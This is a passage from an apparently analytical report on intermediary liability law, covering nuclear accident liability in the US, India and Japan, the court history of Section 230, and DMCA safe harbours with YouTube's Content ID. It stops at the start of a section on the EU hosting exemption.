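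Pricing then determined which reactor makers would dominate. In 1963 GE began selling complete "turnkey" plants at a fixed price, and Westinghouse followed. GE promised that Oyster Creek would generate electricity for 60% less than the AEC had estimated a year earlier. The two companies sold about 14 turnkey plants and lost heavily on them, which smaller rivals could not afford to do. GE and Westinghouse withdrew the offer in mid-1966, but by then utilities believed in the technology, and they ordered another 44 plants within eighteen months without the price guarantee. Utilities were ordering reactors much larger than those with an operating record. According to Cowan, the largest light-water reactor that had been running for at least a year in 1968 had a capacity of 200 megawatts, while the average reactor ordered that year had a planned capacity of 926 megawatts.

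The Navy, the AEC and fixed prices can explain which reactor design won and which firms led the industry, without reference to liability law. The Act covered sodium-cooled and water-cooled reactors on the same terms, so it gave neither an advantage. It probably influenced the outcome indirectly. GE and Westinghouse took on the risk of construction overruns when they offered fixed prices, and they might not have done so if an accident could also have bankrupted them.

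The insurance pool that Congress created in 1975 favoured bigger reactors. It charges the same for every large reactor whatever its output, so owners pay less per megawatt for bigger units. But by 1975 utilities had already ordered nearly all their reactors, and they had been choosing bigger ones for years in the hope of economies of scale.

### Supplier liability in India

India's experience is more informative than America's about how reactor makers respond to the risk of accident claims, because American makers were shielded from those claims. India's Civil Liability for Nuclear Damage Act of 2010 capped what a plant's operator owed the public, but it let the operator recover that money from a supplier whose defective equipment or poor service had caused the accident.

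American companies, including Westinghouse, strongly opposed this rule. *Congress links SHANTI Bill to US nuclear liability push*, published in National Herald, a newspaper close to India's opposition Congress party, reports that the rule was seen as the main obstacle to carrying out the 2008 nuclear agreement between India and the United States. *SHANTI Act*, by the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright, likewise describes the liability exposure as a key reason foreign reactor makers were reluctant to enter the market. No American company sold India a reactor in the fifteen years the rule was in force.

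Russia's state-owned Rosatom, however, kept building at Kudankulam in southern India, where work on two more reactors began in 2017. The two governments had agreed on that site in 1988, so the project was already under way when the 2010 law passed. Still, a state-backed company can bear a risk that a private one will not, so the rule may have affected which foreign suppliers took part as well as how many.

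Liability was one of several obstacles in India. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1962, only two government-owned companies could own and operate nuclear plants, and foreign investors could not invest in them directly, according to World Nuclear News' *India's Lok Sabha passes SHANTI atomic energy bill*. Alvira (2026), in *India's Nuclear Recalibration*, also blames missed targets, delays and the lack of a wider industry for nuclear power supplying only about 3% of India's electricity. The agreement with the United States came two years before the liability law, so there is hardly any earlier period of American sales for comparison.

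India has since replaced both laws with the Sustainable Harnessing and Advancement of Nuclear Energy for Transforming India (SHANTI) Act, which received the president's assent on 20 December 2025 (Sharma, 2026, *Shanti Act Advances Reform, Streamlines and Dilutes Liability*). An operator can now recover money from a supplier only if their contract allows it or if somebody intended to cause the damage. The Act also doubles the operator's liability cap for the largest plants, from 15 billion to 30 billion rupees, according to the law firm Shardul Amarchand Mangaldas (2025). The government pays for damage above the operator's cap, up to an overall limit of roughly $400 million. Critics in The Wire, an Indian news site, object that suppliers no longer answer for defective equipment and that the Act keeps many accident claims out of the civil courts.

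American suppliers have welcomed the change. Maria Korsnick, head of the US industry's Nuclear Energy Institute, said it resolved a two-decade impasse over liability (New Kerala, *SHANTI Act Opens Door for New Day in India-US Nuclear Ties*, 2026). But suppliers had little chance to act on it in the first eight months. The Indian government told Parliament on 23 July 2026 that it had granted no private licences, because it was still drafting the rules (webindia123, *Govt informs Parliament no private nuclear licences granted*, 2026). It put the draft rules out for consultation in August, and the US industry began preparing a detailed response (The New Indian Express, *US nuclear industry set to make detailed submissions to India*, 2026).

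Even a rush of orders would not show the effect of liability alone, because the same Act ended the state monopoly. A lack of orders would be just as hard to interpret. *Back in Play*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, identifies openings for American firms but notes that renewable power with storage is still cheaper than new nuclear plants in most cases.

### Countries without a cap

Japan adopted the opposite combination in its 1961 Act on Compensation for Nuclear Damage, which makes the operator liable without limit but protects suppliers. The law fixes the amount of insurance an operator must hold, but the operator still owes any damages above that amount. Heyes and Liston-Heyes nonetheless list Japan among the countries with a cap. Japanese utilities went on to build more than fifty reactors, some supplied by GE and Westinghouse.

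Germany and Switzerland also have unlimited operator liability, but they are weaker evidence because they adopted it late. Germany removed its cap in 1985, when its last reactors were already under construction. Switzerland removed its cap in a 1983 law, a year before its last reactor, at Leibstadt, started up. Utilities in both countries had decided to invest under the older limits. They finished their plants without a cap, but that was a much easier decision than ordering new plants without one.

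India and Japan both channel liability to the operator. India's 2010 law capped the operator's liability but exposed suppliers, and American reactor makers stayed out of the market. Japan set no cap for operators but protected suppliers, and American makers sold reactors there. The contrast suggests that protecting suppliers did more to get reactors built than capping operators' liability.

But Japan also differed from India in having little domestic fuel, a government that strongly promoted nuclear power, and regional electricity monopolies that could pass their costs on to customers. The utilities' owners may also have doubted that they would ever have to pay without limit. After the Fukushima disaster of 2011, a government-backed fund gave Tokyo Electric Power the money to compensate victims, and in 2012 the fund took majority control of the company. If utilities had expected a rescue,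 unlimited liability would have discouraged them less than the statute implies, although the rescue cost Tokyo Electric's shareholders most of their investment.

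## How did Section 230 grow into a broad immunity?

Congress passed Section 230 largely to reverse a 1995 ruling in which a New York judge exposed an online service to liability because it removed offensive messages. By the end of 1997, a federal appeals court had read the law to protect a service even after a victim complained about a harmful message. Other courts later applied it to claims about how websites work and what they recommend. Since 2018, Congress and the courts have removed part of that protection.

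### Publishers and distributors

Under traditional US defamation law, a publisher such as a newspaper could be liable for a defamatory statement in its pages even if it did not know the statement was defamatory. A distributor such as a bookshop was liable only if it knew or had reason to know about the statement, because booksellers, unlike newspaper editors, cannot read everything they sell.

In *Cubby v. CompuServe* (1991), a federal judge in New York applied the bookshop rule to an online service. CompuServe carried a newsletter called Rumorville in a forum that an outside company managed, and a competitor of the newsletter sued over statements in it. CompuServe had no chance to read the newsletter before it appeared and no reason to know about the statements, so the judge ruled in its favour. *The CompuServe Case* (1992), from the digital rights group EFF, traces the reasoning to a 1959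 Supreme Court decision that refused to hold booksellers strictly liable for obscene books. EFF thought the ruling would protect most online services, with Prodigy as an exception.

Prodigy sold itself as a family-oriented network. Its software screened messages for offensive language, and it appointed "Board Leaders" who could delete messages that broke its guidelines. When a user accused the brokerage Stratton Oakmont of fraud on a Prodigy finance board, the firm sued Prodigy. Prodigy answered that nobody could review 60,000 messages a day by hand. In *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (1995), Justice Stuart Ain of the Supreme Court of New York, a trial court, held that Prodigy was a publisher because of its "conscious choice, to gain the benefits of editorial control".

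Together, the two rulings penalised moderation. A service that deleted nothing was liable only for what it knew about, while a service that deleted some messages could be liable for all the others. Ain recognised this danger but expected the market to reward a family-friendly service enough to offset the extra risk. Ain's ruling did not bind courts elsewhere, and an appeal might have overturned it, but Congress acted within months.

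### What the statute provides

Representatives Christopher Cox and Ron Wyden wrote Section 230 as an alternative to a Senate bill that made it a crime to send indecent material to minors. A conference committee put both into the Communications Decency Act of 1996. The Supreme Court struck down the indecency provisions a year later but left Section 230 in place.

Subsection (c)(1) forbids courts to treat a provider or user of an "interactive computer service" as "the publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provided. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Section 230* (2024), courts apply this protection only if the defendant provides or uses such a service, the claim treats the defendant as a publisher or speaker, and the information came from someone else. The first condition is easy to meet, since courts have applied the term to search engines, social networks,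 broadband companies, libraries and employers that give staff access to computers.

Subsection (c)(2) protects a service that in good faith removes or restricts material it considers obscene, violent, harassing or "otherwise objectionable". It also protects companies that supply filtering tools. Courts have applied (c)(1) to removals too, although lawyers sometimes describe (c)(1) as the rule for material a service leaves up and (c)(2) as the rule for material it takes down. Defendants tend to prefer (c)(1) because it has no good-faith condition.

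The statute leaves several kinds of law in force:

- federal criminal law
- intellectual property law, which is why copyright needed a separate safe harbour in 1998
- federal and state laws on the privacy of electronic communications
- state laws that are consistent with Section 230
- certain sex-trafficking laws, which Congress added in 2018.

A service also remains liable for material it creates or helps to develop. In *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, refused to protect a flat-sharing site that required users to answer questions about their sex, sexual orientation and children. The court reasoned that the site had helped to create the allegedly discriminatory profiles.

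### Liability after notice

Six days after the Oklahoma City bombing of April 1995, someone used an AOL bulletin board to advertise T-shirts that joked about the attack, and told buyers to call Kenneth Zeran in Seattle and ask for "Ken". Zeran had nothing to do with the advertisement. He complained to AOL that day and repeatedly afterwards, but new advertisements kept appearing, and by 30 April he was getting an abusive call about every two minutes.

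Zeran's lawyers accepted that Section 230 stopped him from suing AOL as a publisher, but argued that AOL was still liable as a distributor because Zeran had told it about the messages. The Fourth Circuit rejected this argument in *Zeran v. America Online* (1997). The judges reasoned that a distributor is one type of publisher, so a law that bars publisher liability also bars distributor liability. They saw deciding whether to leave a message up or take it down after a complaint as a publisher's decision.

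The judges also thought liability based on notice would defeat the law's purpose. A service would have to investigate every complaint quickly, and it would be safer to delete whatever anyone complained about, defamatory or not. The service might also stop screening messages, since screening would give it knowledge that made it liable.

*Zeran* turned Section 230 into an immunity by making the defendant's knowledge irrelevant. A service that ignores accurate complaints has the same protection as one that never heard of the problem. The victim can still sue whoever wrote the message, but Zeran never sued the author of the advertisements, who had posted anonymously.

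### From messages to design and recommendations

Other courts adopted *Zeran*'s reasoning, and plaintiffs' lawyers began to look for claims that did not depend on the content of a post. These claims usually failed for about two decades.

In *Jane Doe No. 1 v. Backpage.com* (2016), three women said that traffickers had advertised them on the classified site Backpage when they were minors. They sued over the site's design, including its acceptance of anonymous payments and its removal of identifying data from photographs. The First Circuit held that these were choices about what to publish and how, so Section 230 barred the claims.

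In *Herrick v. Grindr* (2019), Matthew Herrick brought product liability claims against the dating app Grindr. His former boyfriend had set up fake profiles on the app that sent hundreds of men to Herrick's home and workplace looking for sex. Herrick argued that the app was defective because it had no effective way to block an abusive user. The Second Circuit held that Section 230 barred these claims because the harm came from what another user had posted.

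The same court extended the shield to recommendations in *Force v. Facebook* (2019). Victims of Hamas attacks in Israel and their families said that Facebook's algorithms had introduced Hamas supporters to each other and shown them its material. Two of the three judges held that arranging and promoting other people's content is part of publishing it. The third, Robert Katzmann, objected that courts were now protecting "activities that were undreamt of in 1996".

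### Did the courts go beyond the statute?

Rozenshtein's *Interpreting the Ambiguities of Section 230* (2024) argues that *Zeran* rested on flawed reasoning. Congress set out to reverse *Stratton Oakmont*, which had treated publishers and distributors as separate categories, so by writing only "publisher" it may have meant to leave distributors' liability alone. Rozenshtein also doubts that free speech online was Congress's main concern, because the same Act made it a crime punishable by prison to send indecent material to minors. FindLaw's *Zeran v. AOL* likewise calls it ironic that the judges read a free-speech purpose into a law written to encourage screening.

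Rozenshtein responds to the fear that services would stop moderating by arguing that an unmoderated site drives its users away, so large companies would moderate even at some legal risk. Ain made a similar prediction about Prodigy. The argument is less convincing for small sites, and Rozenshtein accepts that many of them might close.

Cox and Wyden have both said that the Fourth Circuit ruled correctly. The text partly supports them. Congress could have reversed *Stratton Oakmont* just by providing that moderating some messages does not make a service the publisher of the rest. It went further and barred courts from treating services as publishers of other people's material, whether they moderate or not. But two sponsors' later accounts cannot establish what the rest of Congress thought it was voting for, and the conference committee's half-page explanation covered only the protection for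 services that restrict objectionable material. Rozenshtein thinks the evidence favours the narrower reading but claims only that the statute is ambiguous.

The dispute about 1996 may matter less if judges would have created a similar rule themselves. *The Erosion of Publisher Liability in American Law* (Skorup and Huddleston 2019), a Mercatus Center paper, shows that courts had by then been relaxing publishers' liability for more than sixty years. In 1933 Florida's Supreme Court refused to hold a newspaper strictly liable for reprinting a news agency's story. Pennsylvania's Supreme Court did the same in 1939 for the broadcaster NBC, after a performer on a sponsored programme called a hotel "rotten". In 1992 a federal judge ruled for local television stations that had carried a CBS report about chemicals on apples, although they had the power to cut it.

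These cases are good evidence that courts were moving away from strict liability, but weaker evidence that they would have reached the result in *Zeran*, which concerned what a service owes after somebody complains. The newspaper and the broadcasters had received no complaint when they passed the material on. Skorup and Huddleston also cite a case that points the other way, in which a California court held in 1952 that a tavern could be liable for a defamatory message on its washroom wall if it had reason to know about the message and failed to remove it. Telephone companies usually escaped liability even when they knew about a defamatory message, but they do not choose or arrange what their customers hear. Under the common law, courts across the country would probably have adopted *Cubby*'s rule, but there is much less evidence that they would have gone as far as *Zeran*. The Congressional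 Research Service also thinks the First Amendment would protect services less than Section 230 does.

### The sex-trafficking exception

After the *Backpage* ruling, Congress passed the Allow States and Victims to Fight Online Sex Trafficking Act (FOSTA) in 2018. It lets victims bring federal civil claims, and states bring criminal charges, over conduct that violates the federal sex-trafficking statute. It also made it a federal crime to run an online service with intent to promote or facilitate prostitution. Congress had amended Section 230 only once before, in 1998, to require services to tell customers about parental controls.

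FOSTA's direct effect in court was small at first. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, found in 2021 that federal prosecutors had used the new crime only once. In 2022 the Ninth Circuit held that victims can use the civil exception only if the website itself, and not just its users, knowingly broke the trafficking law. Some services reacted more strongly than the courts. Craigslist closed its US personal advertisements before the president signed the bill.

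The government also did not need FOSTA to act against Backpage. Section 230 has never blocked federal prosecutions, so federal agents were able to seize the site under older statutes five days before the bill became law.

### Claims that succeed against the shield

*Lemmon v. Snap* (2021) gave plaintiffs a way around Section 230. Three young men died in Wisconsin in 2017 when their car ran off the road after reaching 123 miles per hour. One of them had been using a Snapchat filter that showed how fast the phone was moving. Two of the families sued Snap, saying that many users believed Snapchat would reward them for passing 100 miles per hour and that Snap knew this. The Ninth Circuit let the case proceed because Snap had built the filter itself and could have made its product safer without checking or removing anything a user had written.

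The Supreme Court had a chance to rule on whether Section 230 protects recommendations in *Gonzalez v. Google* (2023). The family of Nohemi Gonzalez, a student whom Islamic State gunmen killed in Paris in 2015, said YouTube had promoted the group's videos. Rozenshtein reports that Justices Thomas, Jackson and Alito were all "confused" at the hearing. The Court resolved the case on the ground that the family had no valid claim under anti-terrorism law, without interpreting Section 230.

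A year later, in *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), the Third Circuit decided the question that the Supreme Court had avoided. Nylah Anderson, who was ten, died after copying a "Blackout Challenge" video that TikTok had recommended. The judges relied on a recent Supreme Court opinion that treated a platform's selection of posts as the platform's own expression. They reasoned that the recommendation was therefore TikTok's own speech, not information provided by someone else, so (c)(1) did not cover it. They suggested that the result might differ if Nylah had found the video by searching for it.

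This reasoning is hard to reconcile with *Zeran*, which protected a service's decisions about what to publish or withdraw. Those decisions are also expression, just as a newspaper expresses itself by choosing which letters to print. If read broadly, *Anderson* would leave little of the shield for any service that ranks its posts. A victim's chances now depend partly on where the case is heard, because in 2025 the Fourth Circuit, which had decided *Zeran*, reached the opposite result in *M.P. v. Meta*. It held that Section 230 barred a claim that Facebook's algorithm had helped to radicalise the man who murdered nine people at a church in Charleston.

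### The social media trials of 2026

Thousands of plaintiffs have built on *Lemmon*'s approach, arguing that social media companies designed their products to be addictive to children. Axios' *Meta, others lose appeal to drop thousands of social media addiction lawsuits* (2026) reports that in March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded $3 million to a young woman who blamed social media addiction for harm to her mental health. In April the highest court in Massachusetts let the state's case against Meta proceed. According to Law360's *Massachusetts High Court Rejects Section 230 Defense In Instagram Addiction Suit* (2026), the judges held that the alleged harm came from Instagram's design, not from the content people posted.

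In June, Meta asked the Los Angeles judge to throw out the verdict. It argued that the woman was addicted to other people's content, not to the platforms (Varona, 2026, *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict*). This argument has some force, because an endless feed needs content to hold anyone's attention. But the Ninth Circuit's test is whether the duty would require a company to monitor what users post. A company can check users' ages or make parental controls harder to bypass without reading any posts. A duty to stop recommending harmful videos is much harder to separate from the videos' content.

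The federal cases, which number more than 3,000 according to Insurance Journal's *Appeals Court* (2026), are before a single judge in California. That judge had already ruled that Section 230 bars some claims about platform features but let others continue. Meta and TikTok appealed immediately.

Defendants in US federal courts normally have to wait for a final judgment before they appeal. A narrow exception covers rulings that a later appeal could not put right, such as a refusal to recognise a defendant's right not to stand trial. Meta argued that Section 230 gave it that right, but on 10 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit disagreed and dismissed the appeals. Judge Jacqueline Nguyen's opinion, which FindLaw reproduces, holds that the section "merely provides a defense to liability".

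Meta's best textual argument relied on a sentence providing that "no cause of action may be brought" under inconsistent state law. Nguyen read it as a rule about preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law. Nguyen pointed out that when Congress wants to spare defendants a trial, it does so explicitly, as in a public health emergency law that makes certain people "immune from suit and liability". Nguyen conceded that the Ninth Circuit had used the word "immunity" loosely, but the court had never decided this question. The Tenth Circuit had reached the same answer in 2016.

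The ruling affects when a company can get an appeals court to enforce Section 230's bar on claims, but it does not narrow the range of claims barred. In Masnick and Beadon's *Section 230*, a collection of posts on the technology blog Techdirt, Mike Masnick sharply attacks the decision. He considers early dismissal the law's true benefit.

Masnick is right that early dismissal matters, especially to small companies, but defendants can still ask the trial judge for it. AOL did so in *Zeran*, where it raised Section 230 as a defence and won before trial. If the judge refuses, defendants no longer have an automatic right to appeal before trial, at least in the western states, although a judge can still permit an early appeal. Losing that right matters most where the law is unsettled, as it is for design claims, because a defendant facing thousands of cases may settle before an appeals court reviews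 the ruling.

Meta estimated that a group of state attorneys general was demanding $1.4 trillion in the case set for the company's next federal trial, according to Ars Technica's *Meta can't stop states' $1.4 trillion lawsuit from going to trial* (2026). The trial court had set the trial for 19 August, and the Ninth Circuit declined to pause it.

### Repeal bills and the trade agreement

Members of Congress have proposed changes ranging from small exceptions to outright repeal. A draft from Senator Warner's office, *Section 230 as a redline*, would remove protection where a service has accepted payment to make speech available or helped fund that speech. It would also turn (c)(1) into an affirmative defence that the service has to prove.

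Other bills would end Section 230 on a set date, in the hope of forcing Congress to agree on a replacement. In 2024 the Republican chair and the senior Democrat of the House Energy and Commerce Committee proposed ending it on 31 December 2025, but the law remained in force after that date. In December 2025 Senators Lindsey Graham, a Republican, and Dick Durbin, a Democrat, introduced a bill to repeal Section 230 two years after the bill's enactment. Congress had not passed the bill by early December 2026, and it will lapse unless it passes before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. In November, senators still hoped to attach online safety measures to the annual defence bill, according to *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation* (Mollenkamp, 2026).

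Repeal may also conflict with trade law, which the Congressional Research Service has examined as a possible limit on changes to Section 230. Article 19.17 of the United States–Mexico–Canada Agreement, in force since 2020, bars the three governments from treating an online service as the creator of other people's material when deciding who is liable for harm that material causes. Like Section 230, the article protects good-faith removal and excludes intellectual property and criminal law. An annex permits FOSTA as an exception.

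The agreement constrains Congress less than this suggests. Under the US law that implements it, a conflicting federal statute prevails over the agreement, so Canada or Mexico could bring a trade dispute but could not stop a repeal. The article also allows a country to comply through court decisions instead of a statute. If Skorup and Huddleston are right about where the common law was heading, the United States could repeal Section 230 and still comply.

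## How did the DMCA safe harbours lead to automated copyright filtering?

The DMCA, which covers the copyright claims that Section 230 leaves out, protects websites that host other people's uploads if they remove infringing material once they learn of it. They do not have to search for it, but YouTube and some other large hosts began to filter uploads. Copyright owners were suing before the courts had settled what the law required, and YouTube's filter later earned money for the owners.

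### The 1998 bargain

Copyright law seriously threatened early online services because someone who copies a work without permission can be liable even without knowing that it was protected. In 1993 a federal judge in Florida held a bulletin board operator liable for Playboy photographs that he said users had uploaded without his knowledge. Other judges were more lenient, so services could not predict what they would owe.

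Copyright owners feared that easy digital copying would lead to widespread infringement, while internet companies feared that legal uncertainty would stifle innovation, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026). Its earlier report, *Safe Harbor for Online Service Providers Under Section 512(c)*, calls the result a "grand bargain". Internet companies got protection from damages in return for helping copyright owners deal with infringing customers.

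Section 512 of *Title 17* of the U.S. Code covers four functions, each with its own conditions.

| Function | Example | Duty after a valid complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Carrying data | A broadband connection | No duty to remove material |
| Caching | A temporary copy that speeds up delivery | Remove the copy if the original is down or a court has ordered its removal |
| Hosting | A video on YouTube | Remove the material promptly |
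| Linking | A search result | Remove the link promptly |

A host keeps its protection only if it meets these conditions:

- It does not know that material is infringing, or know of facts that make infringement apparent. If it finds out, it removes the material promptly.
- It does not profit directly from infringement that it has the right and ability to control.
- It responds promptly to valid complaints, and has registered an agent with the Copyright Office to receive them.
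- It has a policy of closing repeat infringers' accounts "in appropriate circumstances", and reasonably applies it.
- It does not interfere with "standard technical measures" that owners use to identify or protect their works.

Section 512 does not make protection depend on monitoring. Its closest provision to a filtering requirement is the condition that service providers accommodate standard technical measures. Such a measure has to come from an open process with broad agreement between copyright owners and service providers, and the two sides have never agreed on one.

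### One upload, step by step

A record label that finds its song in a wedding video on a hosting site can send the site's agent a notice. The notice identifies the song and the video and states a good-faith belief that the use is unauthorised. The label swears under penalty of perjury only that it is entitled to act for the owner.

The host removes the video and tells the uploader. If the uploader thinks the removal was a mistake, they can send a counter-notice with their name and address. They must swear to that belief under penalty of perjury and accept that the label may sue them in federal court. The host forwards the counter-notice to the label and restores the video 10 to 14 business days after receiving it, unless the label reports that it has sued. A lawful video can therefore stay offline for two weeks or more.

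The DMCA's notice-and-takedown procedure gives hosts a strong reason to remove material and a weaker one to restore it. A host that rejects a valid notice risks losing its protection from the copyright owner's claim. If it ignores an uploader's counter-notice, it loses only its protection from the uploader's claims, and its terms of service probably leave the uploader few claims to bring. Someone who sends a false complaint owes damages only if they knew it was false.

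### What a host has to know

Every large host knows that some of its users infringe copyright. If this general knowledge disqualified a host from the safe harbour, the host would have to search its whole site to stay protected.

Viacom, which owned MTV and Comedy Central, sued YouTube for $1 billion in 2007. YouTube employees had estimated that 75–80% of the site's streams contained copyrighted material. The Second Circuit held in *Viacom v. YouTube* (2012) that this general awareness did not cost YouTube its protection, because a host loses protection only through knowledge of specific infringing items. A host has actual knowledge if it believed a specific item was infringing, and "red flag" knowledge if it knew facts that would have made a specific infringement obvious to a reasonable person.

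The court added that a host cannot deliberately avoid learning about specific infringements. It also held that being able to delete a video does not by itself give a host the "right and ability to control" infringement, since every host can delete videos. Some internal YouTube emails had discussed particular clips, so the judges sent the case back to the trial court, where YouTube won again in 2013. The companies settled in 2014.

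Veoh, a smaller video site, won on similar grounds. Universal Music Group sued it in September 2007, and Judge Howard Matz ruled for Veoh in September 2009, but the company announced its bankruptcy in February 2010. The Ninth Circuit upheld Matz's ruling in December 2011 and issued a revised opinion in 2013 that followed *Viacom* on specific knowledge. The court also refused to make Universal pay Veoh's legal fees.

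Veoh's founder, Dmitry Shapiro, blamed "the distraction of the legal battles" and the wider economy for the company's bankruptcy. In a post quoted in Digital Trends' *Veoh Online Video Service In Bankruptcy*, he wrote that Veoh's "victory in court" and tens of millions of users "were not enough". MediaPost quotes him as saying that the case drained the company's money and that everyone Veoh talked to was "terrified of getting sued immediately".

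That fear had some basis, because Universal had also sued Veoh's investors, although Matz dismissed those claims in 2009 (WilmerHale's *Shelter Capital and Spark Capital Prevail in Copyright Lawsuit*). But founders have a reason to blame a lawsuit. Veoh had also spent $70 million of investors' money, according to Adweek's *Veoh Networks Lays Off Remainder of Staff*. Techdirt, which was sympathetic to Veoh, thought the company had never really caught on. The litigation probably hastened the collapse but may not have been the only cause.

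### Content ID

*Do You See What I See?* (2022) reports that YouTube licensed audio-matching technology from Audible Magic in 2006. YouTube launched its own system, Content ID, in 2007. It was therefore filtering uploads five years before *Viacom* established that general awareness of infringement would not disqualify it from the safe harbour.

A copyright owner gives Content ID a reference copy of a work. The system reduces the copy to a digital fingerprint and compares new uploads with it. When it finds a match, it blocks the video, tracks its audience or collects its advertising revenue for the owner, depending on what the owner has chosen in advance. The option to collect revenue explains much of why the system has lasted. Section 512 offers owners only removal, but they chose to take the revenue in more than 90% of claims in 2025. YouTube had paid them more than $12 billion by the end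 of 2024. Google's *YouTube Copyright Transparency Report* puts the company's investment in its copyright tools at "hundreds of millions of dollars". Costs on that scale may deter new competitors.

According to the latest transparency report, cited in TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025*, only 4,454 copyright owners actively used Content ID, but they accounted for 99.48% of all copyright actions on YouTube. Another 295,531 owners used the ordinary web form to request takedowns.

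Uploaders disputed 12.8 million Content ID claims, or 0.51% of the total, and won 67% of those disputes. About 8.7 million claims were therefore either wrong or undefended, since an owner who does not answer in time loses. The true number of errors could be much higher, because many uploaders earn no advertising revenue and so have no reason to dispute a claim that only diverts it. By comparison, uploaders challenged 9.9% of removals made through the web form.

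If an owner and an uploader keep disagreeing, YouTube eventually restores the video and the owner has to sue. This happened to 10,698 claims in 2025, about four in every million, and fewer than 1% of those led to a lawsuit. For nearly all claims, YouTube's private rules have replaced the procedure Congress wrote.

YouTube restricts access to Content ID because one bad reference file can produce thousands of false claims. TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.2 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2024* describes a news channel that uploaded public-domain NASA footage of a Mars rover. Content ID then made claims against other channels that used the footage, including NASA's own.

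The less restricted tools have problems too. YouTube's reviewers thought more than 6% of removal requests made through the web form in 2025 were probably false claims of ownership. In October 2026, a company that sells an automated takedown tool claimed Samantha Shokin's recording of a 19th-century Bulgarian folk song. YouTube removed the video, put a strike on Shokin's channel and rejected two appeals, according to Novaknown's *YouTube Pulled a Musician's Song on an AI Content Mill's Automated Claim* (2026). The company withdrew its claim within minutes of a reporter's email.

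### How accurate are takedown notices?

Copyright owners also automated their side of the process. Google Search handled about 250,000 takedown requests a year fifteen years ago and more than five billion in 2025 (TorrentFreak's *A DMCA "Bot War"*). Many of the addresses in those requests were not in Google's index in the first place.

The most thorough study of takedown notices is *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (Urban, Karaganis and Schofield, 2016). Its interviews and surveys found that most services still had people handling a modest number of notices. Some large services had automated this work, and a few had also adopted filters like Content ID.

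They also took a random sample of about 1,800 requests from the 108 million in a public archive for six months of 2013, nearly all sent to Google Search, and compared each sampled request with the material it targeted. In 4.2% of the sample, the material was plainly not the work the sender claimed to own, which would mean about 4.5 million mistaken requests across the archive. About 28% raised other questions, such as whether the notice properly identified the work or whether the use was lawful.

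A court might have upheld many of the requests in the 28%, so that figure is not an error rate. The 4.2% is better evidence of error, but it mostly concerns large automated senders and a search engine. Google Image Search attracted more individual senders, and 70% of requests in a separate sample from that service were questionable. One person had sent more than half of the sample, and without that person's requests the figure was about 37%.

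Mistakes in search are also harder to correct. The counter-notice procedure covers only material that a host stores for a subscriber, so a website owner whose page disappears from search results has no equivalent right to have it restored.

### The Copyright Office's verdict

In May 2020 the US Copyright Office's *Section 512 Study* concluded that the balance Congress intended had been "tilted askew". It identified several areas where practice had departed from that intent, including the knowledge standard, repeat-infringer policies and eligibility for protection. The Office proposed adjustments rather than wholesale change. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine summarised the Office's view in the title of its article, *Copyright Office Says Courts Have Construed DMCA Too Favorably for Online Providers* (2020).

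The Office reasoned in part that online services considered the system a success while copyright owners were almost uniformly dissatisfied. The Copyright Alliance, which represents owners, agreed that Section 512 "does not work effectively or efficiently for creators" and said infringement had grown exponentially since 1998. Techdirt's *Does The US Copyright Office Not Know That Copyright Policy's Main Stakeholders* (2020) replied that the Office had left out the public, whose interests copyright is supposed to serve.

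Techdirt makes a good objection. One side's unhappiness with a bargain does not show that the bargain has changed, and the Office's comparison of two groups left out people whose lawful uploads are taken down. But copyright owners did have a real grievance, because under the rule in *Viacom* they have to find each infringing copy themselves, and users can upload it again as soon as it comes down. Content ID solves that problem mainly for the owners YouTube allows to use it.

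### Cox v. Sony

Companies have a reason to meet a safe harbour's conditions only if they might be liable without it. The Supreme Court removed much of the risk of liability in March 2026, in *Cox Communications v. Sony Music Entertainment*.

Cox provides internet connections to about six million subscribers. Over roughly two years, a firm working for Sony and other music companies sent it 163,148 notices about subscribers who were sharing music illegally. Cox issued warnings and suspended accounts, but it cut off only 32 subscribers for infringement while disconnecting hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. A court had earlier ruled that Cox's repeat-infringer policy was inadequate, so the company could not use the safe harbour. A jury awarded the music companies $1 billion.

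All nine justices voted to reverse. Justice Thomas, writing for seven of them, held that a service provider is liable for contributing to a user's infringement only if it intended its service to be used for infringement. A copyright owner can prove this intent by showing that the provider encouraged infringement or that the service has no significant use besides infringement. Continuing to serve a known infringer is not enough.

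Sony argued that this would make the safe harbour pointless. Thomas answered that the DMCA creates defences and does not impose liability. The statute's text supports him, because under it a company's failure to qualify for the safe harbour must not count against its other defences.

Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, agreed that Cox was not liable but thought the majority's rule "consigns the safe harbor provision to obsolescence". Under that rule, a provider could knowingly sell a connection to a customer whom a competitor had cut off for years of piracy. Cox's own lawyer had conceded at the hearing that the safe harbour would no longer do anything. Sotomayor seems to be right about the rule's practical effect for broadband companies.

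Hosts have more reason to keep complying. The ruling did not change vicarious liability, a separate doctrine that applies to a company that profits directly from infringement and has the power to stop it. The appeals court rejected that claim against Cox because Cox charged subscribers a flat fee whatever they did online. A video site that sells advertising beside infringing clips is more exposed. The safe harbour could still protect such a site, because under *Viacom* a host does not lose protection just for having the power to delete videos. The law firm Perkins Coie, in *Supreme Court Narrows Contributory Copyright Infringement Liability for Service Providers*, expects most providers to keep following the DMCA's rules. YouTube also has business reasons to keep Content ID, and European law imposes its own licensing duties on large video sites.

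Early evidence of *Cox*'s effect is limited. Reddit removed 19% more material after copyright complaints in the first half of 2026 than in the previous six months, but its bans of communities for repeat infringement fell by 79%, to 118 (Van der Sar, in *Reddit's Copyright Removals Rise as Repeat Infringer Bans Drop*). The drop is consistent with *Cox* having weakened the incentive to punish repeat infringers, but Reddit gave no reason for it, and nearly half of the period came before the ruling.

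## Why did the EU's hosting exemption survive for more than two decades?

The EU's hosting rule, unlike Section 230, protects a service only until it learns that it is storing something illegal. Legislators could therefore demand more of platforms without abolishing the rule, and in 2022 they copied it almost word for word into the Digital Services Act (DSA). Since December 2025, however, the EU's highest court has sharply narrowed the rule.

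### What the directive provides

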